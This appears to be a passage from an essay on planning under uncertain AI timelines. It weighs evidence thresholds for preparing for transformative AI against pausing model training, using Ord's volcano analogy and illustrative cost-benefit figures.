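The critic is right about mismatched evidence, and Naam's figures show how large the mismatch can be. METR's assessment of Anthropic would also fail the critic's test, because nobody can repeat a study whose main evidence is secret. That is a good reason to give the assessment less weight, but not to ignore it. The same test would rule out confident long timelines, since no replicated study shows that human-level AI is decades away. The second participant has the better argument about the burden of proof, but rejecting a special burden doesn't settle how much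 to discount weak evidence.

### Plans that work for early and late arrival

Ord thinks people should plan for the whole range of timelines instead of trying to pick the correct one. He warns that uncertainty doesn't allow anyone to choose the most convenient date. In his example in Forethought, a mayor hears that a nearby volcano has a 20% chance of erupting next year. She can't ignore the danger just because experts also find it credible that nothing will happen. She also can't wait for certainty, which may come only when the volcano erupts.

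He recommends that governments and academics prepare more for the early arrival of transformative AI. He also thinks that people already working on AI safety may neglect projects that take years to produce results, such as training students or founding a research field. A book, for example, takes about five years to have much effect. If transformative AI has a one-in-five chance of arriving before then, the book keeps about 80% of the value it would otherwise have. If METR's findings doubled that estimate, the book would still keep 60%.

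The world would also have changed by the time of a late arrival. By 2035 other companies or countries might lead, and unemployment might have changed what voters want. Ord therefore advises against plans that depend on today's politics, and against statements that would discredit people who worry about AI if nothing dramatic happens for ten years.

One reader of the Forethought essay agreed with much of it but still thought most people should focus on short timelines, because fewer people have prepared for an early arrival, the world will have changed less by then, and the danger is probably greater. These are reasons to give early dates extra weight in a plan, but they don't make those dates more probable.

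### The burden before acting

Because the evidence an action needs depends on its costs, the same probability can justify one measure and not another. Suppose a government gives AI that can do most office work a 10% chance of arriving within five years. It could spend $200 million on backup systems and plans for displaced workers, which would prevent $4 billion of harm if the AI arrived. It could also halt the training of large models for a year, which would cost $100 billion and prevent $400 billion of harm. (All these figures are invented.)

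preparation: $200 million ÷ $4 billion = 5%

halt: $100 billion ÷ $400 billion = 25%

A 10% chance justifies the preparation but not the halt. The government still sees a 90% chance that the AI won't arrive in time and the $200 million will prevent nothing. To justify the halt, it would need evidence with a likelihood ratio of 3, or about 1.6 bits.

A person can worry about AI and still refuse to buy AI stocks. An investor loses money if progress stalls, but a safety planner has to be prepared in case it continues.

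This reasoning can justify too much. By the same calculation, a one-in-10-million chance of preventing $10,000 trillion of harm is worth $1 billion, so anyone with a frightening enough story could demand that much. A 10% probability isn't open to this objection in the same way, but the estimate of harm prevented may be. If the preparation has only a one-in-four chance of working, its expected benefit falls from $400 million to $100 million, and the government shouldn't pay for it.

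Rough estimates need a further discount, because the project that looks best is often the one whose benefits somebody has overestimated most. Under a simple statistical model, the share of a project's apparent advantage over an average project that we should believe is:

variation among projects ÷ (variation among projects + error in the estimate)

Both quantities are variances, the squares of the typical differences. If the typical error is as large as the typical difference between projects, half of the apparent advantage remains. If the error is ten times as large, about 1% remains. One participant in the forum dispute suggested dividing the benefits of a cause by 100 if it is ten times less certain than another. For the two cases above, the right factor is about 50, and it approaches 100 only when both estimates are very poor.

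Waiting for better evidence also has risks. Zinner notes that benchmark trends show faster research only after it has happened. That is why it matters that Anthropic's policy lets expected acceleration count towards its threshold. Once it meets the threshold, Anthropic plans to record critical development work and use AI to look for dangerous behaviour by people and AI systems. Acting too early can also do harm, and Hassabis says bad regulation is worse than none.

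Lifland and colleagues want an industry-wide pause followed by an international agreement, and their probabilities might justify this. A reader who gives their 2027 forecast only a 10% chance could reasonably oppose the pause because of its downsides, but still want every leading company to monitor its AI research and let outsiders see the evidence.
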